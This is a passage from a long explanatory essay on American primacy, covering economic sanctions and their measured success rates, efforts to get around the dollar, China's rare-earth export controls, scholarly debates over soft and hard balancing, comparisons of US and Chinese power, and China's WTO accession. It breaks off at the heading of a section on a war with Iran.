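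| Russia, from 2022 | The United States, the EU and others froze about $300 billion of central bank reserves and cut some banks off SWIFT | The economy shrank by a little over 1 percent in 2022, then grew | Continued the war |

The Treasury credits sanctions with pushing Iran to negotiate in 2015. They surely helped, and Iran's foreign minister said the deal would depend on whether Washington lifted them. But the Obama administration had also dropped the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. In 2018 the Trump administration revived that demand and added eleven others, including an Iranian withdrawal from Syria. Iran lost more oil income the second time and conceded less, so economic damage can't explain the different results. A government has little reason to give in if the demands are too great, or if it expects the sanctions to return after the next American election.

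Russia was a much larger target. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. But Western governments had exempted most energy payments from sanctions because Europe needed the gas, and Russia earned over $220 billion more abroad in 2022 than it spent there. This surplus made up for much of the money it could no longer access.

### How often do sanctions succeed?

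Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott built the most widely used sanctions dataset. They give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A product of 9 or more counts as a success. Partial success with a substantial contribution from sanctions (3 × 3) therefore qualifies, but complete success with only a small contribution (4 × 2) does not. Their 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, about a third, and the 2007 edition found a similar rate across more cases.

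In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes. He wanted to know whether sanctions could replace military force, so he counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand and there was no better explanation for the concession.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, settled the matter | 18 |
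| The target never made the concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence doesn't allow a verdict | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

That leaves 5 successes in 115 cases, or about 4 percent. Elliott replied that her team had asked whether sanctions help, including when a government also uses force. Pape's figure is the better guide for a government that hopes to avoid a war, while Elliott's is better for one that will use every means it has.

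Both counts measure whether the target gave in, which can miss what sanctions achieve. Saddam never convinced Washington that he had disarmed, but he had given up his weapons programs while inspectors were in the country and his income was cut off. Judged by disarmament, the embargo achieved much of its purpose.

Governments that yield to a warning also tend to be missing from such lists, as Miller argued about nuclear programs. Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that targets conceded more when sanctions were threatened than after they began. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats, but nobody can count the warnings officials gave in private. Some of those worked and others failed unnoticed, so the true success rate is probably higher than the published ones by an unknown amount.

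These datasets also end in 2000 or 2005, before most of the financial measures in this history, so their averages are weak evidence about the effects of cutting a country off from dollars. The Treasury has not supplied the missing evidence. By 2021, sanctions had been its tool of first resort for twenty years, but its review that year did not assess its 37 sanctions programs individually and recommended developing a systematic way to do so.

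### Ways around the dollar

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across the border. A European firm buying Iranian pistachios would pay another European firm that was selling medicine to Iran, and an Iranian partner company would match the payments in Iran. This could work only if Iran sold about as much to Europe as it bought, but Iran's main export was oil, which European refiners were afraid to buy. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

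China's central bank launched CIPS, a system for settling payments in yuan, in 2015. It handles around $100 billion a day, compared with nearly $2 trillion for its dollar counterpart, CHIPS, and many foreign banks still send it payment instructions over SWIFT. International payments in China's digital currency are smaller still, at about $50 million a day according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation*, while currency markets trade $9.6 trillion a day.

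Banks can use CIPS, China's yuan payment system, to settle payments that Washington would block, but banks that need dollars for other business are still vulnerable to US sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the US financial system if they financed Russia's arms industry. Large Chinese banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments, even in yuan, and Chinese exports to Russia dipped the following spring.

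Firms with little to lose from US sanctions are much harder to deter. After the Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, from the US financial system in 2012, it served for years as China's main channel for payments to Iran. Small independent refineries in China later became Iran's best customers, and by 2024 Iran was again exporting around 1.5 million barrels of oil a day. The sanctions no longer stopped the trade, though they still cost Iran money because buyers demanded discounts.

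Russia now does much of its trade in yuan and roubles. Realnoe Vremya's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года* reports a claim by Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin official, that the dollar and euro together had fallen to 15 percent of Russia's international settlements by the end of 2025. A seller paid in a local currency must then find something to buy with it. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister complained that his country had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not spend. India said in September 2026 that BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes both countries, had no proposal for a common currency.

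### Who is leaving the dollar?

The dollar made up 71.1 percent of the world's foreign exchange reserves in 2000, according to the Federal Reserve's *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (2023). By the end of June 2026, its share had fallen to 56.7 percent, according to the latest IMF figure reported in Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf*. The euro had 20.6 percent and the yuan had 2.1 percent.

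Sanctions probably explain little of that decline. The dollar's share of reserves fell by five of the fourteen points in 2002 alone, when the euro was new and rising and the Treasury's sanctions list was still short. The share was down to 58.4 percent at the end of 2022, the year of the freeze on Russia's reserves, and has fallen by less than two points since. The IMF's *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) explains that the share also falls when the dollar weakens, because reserves in other currencies are then worth more in dollars. In the spring of 2026, though, the euro's share rose mainly because central banks bought euros.

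Brad Setser and Alex Etra doubt that the figure matters much, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that governments have moved dollars from official reserves into state banks and pension funds. Chinese state banks hold almost as many foreign assets as China's central bank. The IMF's figures leave out the dollars that governments have moved, but American sanctions could still reach many of them.

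In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell finds that the governments trying to reduce their reliance on the dollar are mainly those under American sanctions and those with reason to expect them. Russia sold about four-fifths of its US Treasury bonds in the spring of 2018, weeks after Washington sanctioned several Russian tycoons. Such governments have had more success moving their own reserves out of dollars than moving their trade, where private companies help choose the currency.

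Even a determined effort to get around financial sanctions can fail. By January 2022 Russia had cut the dollar to about 11 percent of its reserves, but it held a third of them in euros. When Europe joined the freeze, Russia still lost access to roughly half of its reserves. Western governments could not reach its yuan or the gold in its own vaults.

Other central banks noticed, and from 2022 to 2024 they bought more than 1,000 tons of gold a year, about twice the earlier pace. The IMF's figures for each currency's share of reserves exclude gold, so they understate how far some countries have diversified away from the dollar. But fear of sanctions can't be the only motive, since the biggest buyer in 2024 was Poland, an American ally.

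McDowell's findings suggest that the dollar can keep its lead worldwide while Washington loses leverage over the governments it most wants to pressure. The Treasury raised a similar concern in 2021, warning that adversaries "and some allies" were already using the dollar less.

### China's chokepoint

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strongest magnets in cars and missiles. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition fits a dominant refiner as well as a banking hub.

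In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Within weeks, carmakers outside China were halting production lines for lack of rare-earth magnets. In October, China added five more elements and extended its rules to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used this kind of rule on foreign-made goods for semiconductors.

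Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in South Korea three weeks later. China suspended the October rules for a year, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China had thus pressured Washington into relaxing one of its own controls, which Iran and Russia had never achieved by similar means. On November 9, 2026, China extended its pause by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The April 2025 license requirements remain in force. China has also kept its ban on selling gallium, germanium and several other materials to American military users, though it has suspended the wider ban on sales to the United States (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of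 critical minerals* (2026)).

Other countries will probably find China's rare earth chokepoint easier to escape than the dollar. One government can pay for a mine or a refinery, but a new payment network is of little use until many others join it. After China held back rare earth shipments in 2010, Japan began looking for other suppliers and financed an Australian producer. More than a decade later, it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from around 90 percent.

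## Did other states balance against the United States?

Central banks that swapped dollars for gold were protecting themselves against American financial sanctions. Waltz and Layne had expected other governments to build up their armies and form alliances to offset American power as a whole. In the 1990s none did. Russia, China, Germany and France formed no alliance against the United States, and all but China spent less on their armed forces than before. By 2006 Layne had conceded that his prediction and Waltz's were wrong.

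Layne gave three reasons why other states had not balanced against the United States. Other major powers had cause to side with it as well as to resist it. The likely challengers, including Japan, all had serious problems at home. And states find it harder to bring down an established leader than to stop a rising one. He still accepted the theory and thought China's rise might be fulfilling the prediction late.

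### Why no alliance formed

Scholars give four main explanations for why other states did little to balance against the United States: the size of its lead, its distance from other major powers, the safety that nuclear weapons provide, and the benefits other states got from American protection and trade.

The size of the American lead can't fully explain why other states didn't balance against it. In 2006 Japan, Germany, China, Britain, France and Russia together had a larger economic output than the United States. In the *Introduction* to a journal issue on American power, Simms (2011) also thinks that Europe, China and others could have afforded to match the United States. But the six countries together spent only about half as much as the United States on their armed forces. To match it, they would have had to nearly double their military budgets and then rely on one another in a crisis.

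That second condition was probably harder to meet. Around the time of the Kosovo war, Yevgeny Primakov proposed a "strategic triangle" of Russia, China and India, but nothing came of it. India had just justified its 1998 nuclear tests by citing the danger from China.

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, thinks other states did not form a military coalition against the United States because they did not fear being conquered. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), he argues that earlier coalitions formed against rulers who seized territory, and that the United States did not need to do this to gain wealth or military reach. Russia, China and India were also protected by their nuclear weapons, and the United States stayed out of their separatist conflicts.

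The likely explanation differs by country. Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons, so the security such weapons provide can't explain their restraint, but American protection and open markets can. China is the most useful case because the main change was that its power gap with the United States narrowed. It still had nuclear weapons and an ocean between it and the United States, and trade between the two countries grew enormously, yet it armed as the gap narrowed. This suggests that the gap was a large part of what had restrained it. Distance also matters. As China has grown, Japan, Australia and India have all drawn closer to Washington, even though China is weaker than the United States, and China is the nearer of the two.

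### The idea of soft balancing

In the summer of 2005, the journal *International Security* published four articles on whether soft balancing was under way. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) argued that major powers were using it to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He warned that hard balancing could follow if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral policies, and he urged the administration to renounce the systematic use of preventive war.

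Paul gives three conditions under which governments should choose this course: the leader's conduct worries them but does not yet threaten their independence, they depend on the leader for security or markets that nobody else can supply, and their resistance is mild enough that the leader can't easily retaliate. A veto by a permanent member of the Security Council fits all three, since it has almost no downside for that member and withholds the approval that many countries want before they send troops.

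Soft balancing is older than unipolarity. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long 2015) describes how Latin American governments, unable to stop American interventions by force, spent the early twentieth century building international norms against them. The United States accepted a rule of nonintervention at conferences in 1933 and 1936. Soft balancing may therefore work better over decades than over the months before a war.

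### The opposition to the Iraq war

On February 10, 2003, France, Germany and Russia jointly called for stronger inspections in Iraq instead of war. On March 5 they declared that they would not let a resolution authorizing force pass, and China took the same position the next day. To pass the resolution, the United States needed nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto. It could count on four votes, its own and those of Britain, Spain and Bulgaria, and it stopped seeking the resolution on March 17. France and Germany had also held up NATO's plans to defend Turkey in case of war, though they eventually relented.

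Turkey caused the more immediate military problem. The Pentagon wanted to send a division through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north, and the governing party's leaders had agreed in return for aid and a say over Iraq's Kurdish region. On March 1 parliament voted 264 to 250 in favor, with 19 abstentions. The rules required a majority of all members present, which was 267 of 533, so the motion failed by three votes. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2005) cites news reports that some members may not have known how the rule worked.

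| | What it cost Washington | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The stand in the Security Council | No UN mandate, so fewer troops and less money from others | The invasion began on March 20 |
| The Turkish vote | No large attack from the north; the division's equipment had to sail on to Kuwait | Baghdad fell in three weeks |

The lack of a UN mandate in 2003 left the United States with fewer foreign troops and less foreign money than it had in 1991. In 1991 about 255,000 of the coalition's troops came from other countries, and other governments paid some $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003 fewer than 50,000 foreign troops joined the invasion, nearly all of them British, and American taxpayers paid most of the cost. That July, India turned down an American request for about 17,000 soldiers and said it could reconsider if there were an explicit UN mandate. The effect of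 the Turkish vote is less certain. Donald Rumsfeld later blamed it for the insurgency, arguing that an attack from the north would have caught more of Saddam's loyalists, but the division meant for that attack reached Iraq in April and the insurgency grew anyway.

The opposition also faded quickly. Two days into the war, the French president, Jacques Chirac, vowed to block any resolution that let the Americans and British administer Iraq. In May, France voted for a resolution that recognized the two countries as the occupying powers and gave them control of Iraq's oil income. Paul counts the resolution of June 2004, which returned partial sovereignty to an Iraqi government, as a partial victory for the war's opponents. But by then the insurgency had given Washington its own reasons to hand over power.

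### Balancing or ordinary disagreement?

Brooks and Wohlforth object that Pape, Paul and others never ruled out simpler motives. A government might oppose Washington to make money, to deal with a local danger, to please its voters, or because it thinks a policy is foolish. They say an action counts as balancing only if it promises a real limit on American power and the government is willing to give up something else it values.

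By that standard, opposition to the Iraq war looks like weak evidence of balancing. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany was losing an election until he came out firmly against the war, which his party's activists and eastern voters already opposed. Russia hoped to collect about $8 billion in Iraqi debt and keep an oil contract worth some $12 billion, and Putin joined the opposition only after Chirac assured him that France and Germany would lead it. France had discussed sending up to 15,000 troops. When Chirac learned in January that Bush would invade regardless of what the inspectors found, he offered to criticize the war but not obstruct it, provided nobody asked for a second UN resolution. Tony Blair needed that resolution to satisfy British voters, so the dispute continued in public.

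Brooks and Wohlforth describe most of this resistance to the United States as bargaining. France wants the Security Council to matter because it has a veto there. In late 2002 that interest drew France toward approving an invasion of Iraq, which is hard to explain as an attempt to check American power.

Their evidence on motives is strong, but their test is almost impossible to pass. They count a government as balancing only if it fears American power as a direct threat and accepts sacrifices to reduce it. Paul describes governments that are uneasy but not frightened and want to resist without sacrificing much. If unease is enough, though, balancing becomes hard to distinguish from any quarrel between allies. Neither side offers a measure that the other would accept.

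In the issue that Simms introduces, the political scientist Erik Voeten asks instead whether Schröder would have done the same during the Cold War. In 1983 Chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted American missiles whose deployment most Germans wanted to postpone, because West Germany depended on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union. Twenty years later, with no Soviet threat, Schröder could follow his voters without endangering his country, even if he never thought about the balance of power. This seems the most useful point in the debate because it explains how unipolarity could produce more resistance without anyone intending to end unipolarity.

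### The indicators and the leash

States engaged in hard balancing against the United States would be expected to raise military spending and form alliances that oblige their members to fight. Soft balancing would include refusing it bases, helping its enemies, forming trade groups that exclude it, and trying to constrain it through institutions. In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) find neither in the evidence, and think that what others call soft balancing looks like normal diplomatic friction. They argue that states did not balance because American strategy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups.

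The record up to 2005 mostly supports Brooks and Wohlforth's conclusion that other states were not balancing against the United States. European defense spending had fallen since the Cold War. Russia was building a reactor worth up to $1 billion for Iran, an American adversary, but the Russian nuclear industry badly needed customers. When evidence of secret Iranian nuclear work emerged in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept tougher inspections and got it to agree to send the reactor's used fuel to Russia. China's rising military budget fits their conclusion less well. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute Chinese arms purchases largely to the long-standing dispute over Taiwan, but by 2005 China was also buying missiles intended for use against American aircraft carriers.

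Layne argues that these indicators miss "leash-slipping", his term for arming to act without American permission. The European Union's plan for a 60,000-strong reaction force is an obvious possible example. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Europeans wanted the force because they expected the United States to lose interest in problems like the Balkan wars, and that it would mostly have complemented American forces. Both accounts hold that Europeans wanted to be able to act alone, but they disagree about whether Europeans were worried that the United States was too strong or that it was too likely to leave.

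The timing supports Brooks and Wohlforth. European defense budgets barely moved after the invasion of Iraq, when American power was most alarming. They rose after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and much faster after 2022, as Russia fought in Ukraine and Trump cast doubt on American protection. Layne can point to a smaller episode in January 2026, when several European allies sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland at Denmark's invitation after Trump renewed his demand for the island. Trump threatened them with tariffs and dropped the threat within days. By Paul's reasoning, a claim on an ally's territory should make balancing more likely.

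### Shanghai and BRICS

China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organization in June 2001. At first it dealt with borders, separatists and Islamist militants. After the September 11 attacks, its members supported the American war in Afghanistan, which removed a threat they had been unable to remove themselves.

In July 2005 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) asked the United States and its partners to set a date for leaving their Central Asian bases. Weeks later Uzbekistan gave the Americans six months to leave. It also resented Washington for wanting an inquiry into the killing of hundreds of protesters in the city of Andijan that May. Kyrgyzstan had signed the SCO declaration too, but it raised the rent on the American base there and let the base stay until 2014.

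India and Pakistan joined the SCO in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. The organization has no mutual defense clause, and growth has made it less able to act against anyone. India and Pakistan fought each other for four days in May 2025. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran that June, no other member fought in its defense.

BRICS began as an investment bank's acronym for Brazil, Russia, India and China, whose leaders held their first summit in 2009. South Africa joined soon afterward, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia followed in 2024 and 2025. The members want more say in world finance, but several also depend on the United States. Egypt gets about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the Emirates host American forces. In March 2022 the group's development bank stopped new lending to Russia, one of its founders, because the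 bank needed to keep borrowing on Western markets.

Neither group meets Brooks and Wohlforth's standard for balancing, since no member has given up much to limit American power. But both groups give a sanctioned government a place to trade and appear in public, which makes it harder to isolate.

### Russia, China and the return of hard balancing

Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001 that required them to consult about threats but not to defend each other. In 2005 Brooks and Wohlforth doubted that the partnership would deepen, partly because the two countries traded little. Their trade grew from about $21 billion in 2004 to about $245 billion in 2024.

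Much of the change followed Russia's break with the West over Ukraine. After 2014 China bought advanced Russian air defenses and fighters, and the two air forces began joint bomber patrols in 2019. In February 2022, weeks before the full-scale invasion, Putin and Xi declared a friendship with "no limits" and opposed NATO enlargement. China has since bought Russian oil and sold Russia electronics and machine tools that Russian arms factories need. But China has not recognized the annexation of Crimea or sent troops.

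Writers disagree about what to call the relationship between Russia and China. In *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, Korolev (2024) counts more than 30 interpretations of "alignment" in the literature and very few attempts to measure it. He proposes judging such ties by stages. Russia and China have gone well beyond diplomacy, but they still have no duty to fight for each other. Russia did accept such a duty toward North Korea in June 2024, which gave North Korea a patron again after it had lost its main one in 1991. Within months, North Korean soldiers were fighting Ukrainian troops.

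China's buildup is the clearest case of hard balancing in the period. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's share of world military spending rose from about 4 percent in 2006 to about 12 percent in 2024. Layne had described China's earlier policy as "economic prebalancing", which means catching up in wealth and technology first to avoid provoking the leader too soon. The spending figures are consistent with that account, since China has kept military spending at roughly 2 percent of its output or less and funded the expansion through economic growth. They are also consistent with a country buying more of everything as it gets richer. But many of the weapons China bought are useful mainly for keeping American forces out of the western Pacific, which supports Layne's account.

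### Joining, free-riding and hedging

Most governments never tried to balance against the United States. In early 2003, as France and Germany organized against the Iraq war, eighteen other European governments signed letters supporting the American position. Thirteen were from former communist states, several of which were waiting to join NATO. Poland sent about 200 troops to the invasion and later led a multinational division in Iraq.

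Other allies let the United States pay for their defense. The Stimson Center's *A Free World That Works* criticizes countries sheltered by American power for cutting their armies and expanding their welfare states. Blankenship (2025), in *Achieving burden-sharing*, recalls that Robert Gates, then the American defense secretary, warned NATO allies about this in 2011. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a smaller American role abroad, blames primacy for discouraging allied effort. Primacy can't explain why some protected allies spend much more than others. Blankenship (2024), in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, points to their size and nearness to a threat as reasons. In 2024 Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine, spent more than 4 percent of its output on defense, while Spain spent about 1.3 percent.

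Hedging states keep useful ties with both sides so that neither can dictate to them. Vietnam refuses all alliances and foreign bases, and in 2023 gave the United States the same top diplomatic rank as China and Russia. India holds naval exercises with the United States, Japan and Australia, buys Russian air defenses, and belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. In August 2025 Trump imposed an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. At the end of that month Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years.

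| Type of state | Usual response | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear power that wants influence over its neighbors (China, Russia) | Diplomatic resistance, then arms and partnerships | When Washington backs a neighbor it wants to control, and when it can afford to |
| Ally close to a threat (Poland, Japan) | Joining the leader and, under pressure, rearming | When a nearby power looks more dangerous than the United States |
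| Ally far from a threat (Spain, or Germany before 2022) | Free-riding, with occasional open dissent | When American protection seems secure and dissent is cheap |
| Regional power with rivals of its own (India, Vietnam) | Hedging | When both sides have something to offer |
| Weak state that Washington threatens (North Korea, Iran) | Arms, nuclear programs and a search for a patron | Almost at once |

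Governments can quickly move closer to or further from the United States. In 2016 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, announced his country's "separation" from the United States while visiting Beijing. In 2023 his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases, as Chinese ships harassed Philippine boats in the South China Sea.

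## When and why did American primacy erode?

A government that hedges between Washington and Beijing has to judge how much of the American lead will last. The date when that lead began to shrink depends on what one counts. China's output passed that of the United States in 2014 by one common measure, but by another it has fallen further behind since 2021.

### Measuring the gap

At market exchange rates, the American economy produced about $30.8 trillion in 2025 and the Chinese economy about $19.6 trillion, or 64 percent as much. China's share of world output peaked at 18.5 percent in 2021 and fell to 16.6 percent in 2025, according to Statistics Times (2026), which compiles IMF figures. Adjusted for inflation, China's economy still grew faster than the American economy over those years, but its growth looked slow in dollars because American prices rose quickly, Chinese prices hardly moved,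 and the yuan lost value.

Purchasing-power parity avoids this problem by valuing the same haircut or washing machine at the same price in both countries. By this measure, China's economy has been larger than America's since 2014, according to IMF data in Statistics Times (2025). DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*, citing the World Bank, puts Chinese output in 2025 at $41.2 trillion, a third more than America's. Purchasing-power figures are the better guide to what Beijing can buy at home, such as soldiers and shipyard labor, but market rates are better for oil, foreign aid and imported machinery, for which China pays world prices.

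The United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces in 2025 and China an estimated $336 billion, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*. The American budget was almost eleven times China's in 2006 and is now a little less than three times as large. Part of the latest narrowing may not last, since American spending fell 7.5 percent in 2025 mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Spending in the rest of the world rose 9.2 percent, according to *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, 2026).

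Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects to all such totals, because a populous country has to feed, police and care for its people before it can use anything abroad. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost the Opium Wars. He would rather subtract those costs directly, but as a simple substitute he multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which he treats as a rough sign of how efficiently a country can fight (ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*). With current figures, the sum looks like this:

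| | GDP ($ trillion) | People (million) | GDP per person ($ thousand) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.8 | 342 | 90 | 2,772 |
| China, market rates | 19.6 | 1,405 | 14 | 274 |
| China, purchasing power | 41.2 | 1,405 | 29.3 | 1,207 |

The United States leads by ten to one at market rates and by 2.3 to one at purchasing power parity. But the index amounts to GDP squared divided by population, so of two countries with the same GDP, the one with fewer people scores higher. At market rates, Switzerland scores about ten times as high as India. The index is a useful check on raw GDP but a poor guide to which country could defeat another.

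The index also shows the American lead shrinking. The next table compares 2025 with the 2006 figures that Ikenberry and colleagues used. Statisticians have since revised some of those figures, so the changes are approximate.

| China as a share of the United States | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, market rates | 20% | 64% |
| Output, purchasing power | 43% | 134% |
| Military spending | 9% | 35% |
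| Beckley's product, market rates | 1% | 10% |
| Beckley's product, purchasing power | 4% | 44% |

Beckley uses his index to argue that China is weaker than it looks, and he may be right about China's level of power. But the same index shows China's relative power growing about tenfold in two decades, more than any other measure in the table shows.

### Is the system still unipolar?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) accepted in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the American lead had narrowed. They called the years after the Cold War "total unipolarity" and the present "partial unipolarity", in which the United States is still well ahead but rivals are more willing to test it. They counted thirteen kinds of military system that support command of the commons, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport aircraft. China had less than a fifth of the American total in eight of them and more than a third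 in only two, military satellites and large surface warships. In 2021, China earned almost $12 billion from foreign users of its patents and other intellectual property, while the United States earned $125 billion.

Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, replied that great powers have never had to be equals. Austria-Hungary counted as a great power in 1914 despite its backward economy, and the Soviet Union never matched American technology. In his view, a state qualifies if it can influence the other powers' calculations in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. He also pointed to Washington's behavior, as American planners say they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time and are recruiting India and Japan to help against China.

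Brooks and Wohlforth answered that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would all pass Shifrinson's test, which would make every period multipolar. They have a point, but their own count measures the ability to fight anywhere in the world, and China mainly needs to fight near its own coast. In the same exchange, the former Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan accepted their figures but called them "beside the point", because a state that controls an important resource can have great influence without a large army.

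Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2023 that Washington could use economic pressure without worrying much about retaliation, since China's strongest weapon was to sell its American bonds. China's rare earth controls in 2025 showed that they were wrong and supported Kausikan's argument. They are still right that no country can match American forces worldwide. *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World*, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy, expects either two poles or a "lopsided" multipolarity with the United States first among unequals, which is fairly close to partial unipolarity.

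### China's entry into the World Trade Organization

The American share of world output at market exchange rates has barely fallen, from 27.5 percent in 2006 to about 26 percent in 2025. China's share tripled, while Japan's dropped from 9.1 percent to less than 4 percent and those of Germany, Britain and France also shrank. So the American lead narrowed mainly because China grew, and the shares of American allies fell more than that of the United States.

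Critics often say that Washington helped create its own rival by supporting China's entry into the WTO. China had applied to join the organization's predecessor in 1986, and in November 1999 it agreed on terms with the Clinton administration. Chinese goods had entered the United States at normal, low tariffs since 1980, but the president had to renew those tariffs every year and Congress could object. The United States could get the full benefit of China's concessions only if Congress made the arrangement permanent. The House agreed by 237 votes to 197 in May 2000 and the Senate by 83 to 15 that September. George W. Bush, then running for president, also supported it. China joined the WTO on December 11, 2001.

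In a March 2000 speech, Clinton called the deal for China to join the World Trade Organization "a one-way street", because China would open its markets while the United States would only keep its own open. The US International Trade Commission had estimated that China's tariff cuts would raise American exports to China by about 10 percent and imports from China by about 7 percent. Clinton also hoped that private business and the internet would loosen the Communist Party's control, and he joked that censoring the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but he said membership would not guarantee political reform. Like the 1992 Pentagon draft, the strategy relied partly on giving other powers a stake in the American-led order.

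Trade grew far more than the commission had expected. American imports from China rose from $100 billion in 2000 to $321 billion in 2007, while exports rose from $16 billion to $63 billion. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott traced much of the effect to the end of the annual renewals. If Congress had refused one, the average tariff would have risen from about 4 percent to 37 percent. Once that risk was gone, firms moved production to China with more confidence. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Shoppers gained from lower prices, but the losses fell heavily on particular factory towns.

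Hopes that China would liberalize politically failed. The Communist Party learned to censor the internet effectively, and under Xi Jinping it tightened its control over private business. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" on terms that did not produce an open market.

Keeping China out of the WTO would probably not have been enough to preserve the American lead. China's economy was already growing by about 10 percent a year in the 1990s, when the United States renewed its normal trade status annually. Washington could probably have blocked China's entry, since the WTO admits members by consensus, but China would then have kept its own trade barriers while selling to Americans on the old terms. To slow China's growth, the United States would also have had to raise its tariffs and persuade Europe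 and Japan to do the same.

In 2001 the Chinese economy was about 13 percent of the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and it then grew by almost 12 percent a year in dollars. By a rough calculation, if exclusion had lowered that rate by one percentage point until 2025, without affecting American growth, China would now be at about 51 percent instead of 64. A two-point cut, which is a lot to expect from one trade decision, would have left it at about 41 percent, its actual level in 2010.

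Refusing China's accession might therefore have delayed its rise by a decade or more, which would have mattered for Taiwan, but it would not have preserved the American lead of 2001. It would also have treated China as an enemy at a time when its leaders were avoiding confrontation. Washington also had a milder option, which it mostly ignored. The accession terms let it restrict sudden surges of Chinese imports for twelve years. Bush never used that power, and Barack Obama used it once, on tires. Using it more often would have spared some factory towns, though it would hardly have changed the balance of power.

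### Wars, the financial crisis and politics at home

Brown University's Costs of War project put the price of the wars after September 2001 at about $8 trillion. That includes some $2.2 trillion for the future care of veterans, so the United States had spent about $5.8 trillion by 2022, or roughly 1.6 percent of its GDP over those years. Some of that money went to American workers and firms. The spending can't explain why China's economy grew from an eighth the size of the American one to almost two-thirds. The wars did more damage to military preparation. The Pentagon spent more than $40 billion on trucks that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but these would be of little use against the missiles China was building in the same years.

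The financial crisis that began in American mortgage markets made the United States' lead seem to shrink suddenly. American output fell by about 4 percent between late 2007 and mid-2009, while China kept growing, helped by a huge stimulus. At market rates, China's output rose from a quarter of America's in 2007 to 41 percent in 2010. An earlier article by Brooks and Wohlforth describes how commentators cited the crisis and China's rise together as proof that unipolarity was over. But the American economy later recovered better than Europe's or Japan's, so the crisis did little lasting harm to its relative size. The crisis may have had a more lasting effect on how Chinese leaders saw the United States. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, a China scholar who later worked for President Biden, argues from party documents that it convinced them that the United States was weakening, and that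 they became more assertive as a result.

Political change in the United States has greatly affected how the country uses its resources, with little effect on the resources themselves. Washington negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, partly to limit China's influence in Asia. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2017. The other eleven countries, led by Japan, completed a version without the United States, and China has since applied to join.

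The causes also reinforced one another. Autor and colleagues found that areas exposed to Chinese imports shifted toward the Republicans in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016, and Trump campaigned against both the trade deals and the Iraq war. Economic catch-up is still by far the largest cause, because it would have narrowed the gap even without the wars, the crisis or Trump. Politics has become more important since 2017, as allies have had to ask whether the United States will use its power on their behalf.

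### The war with Iran

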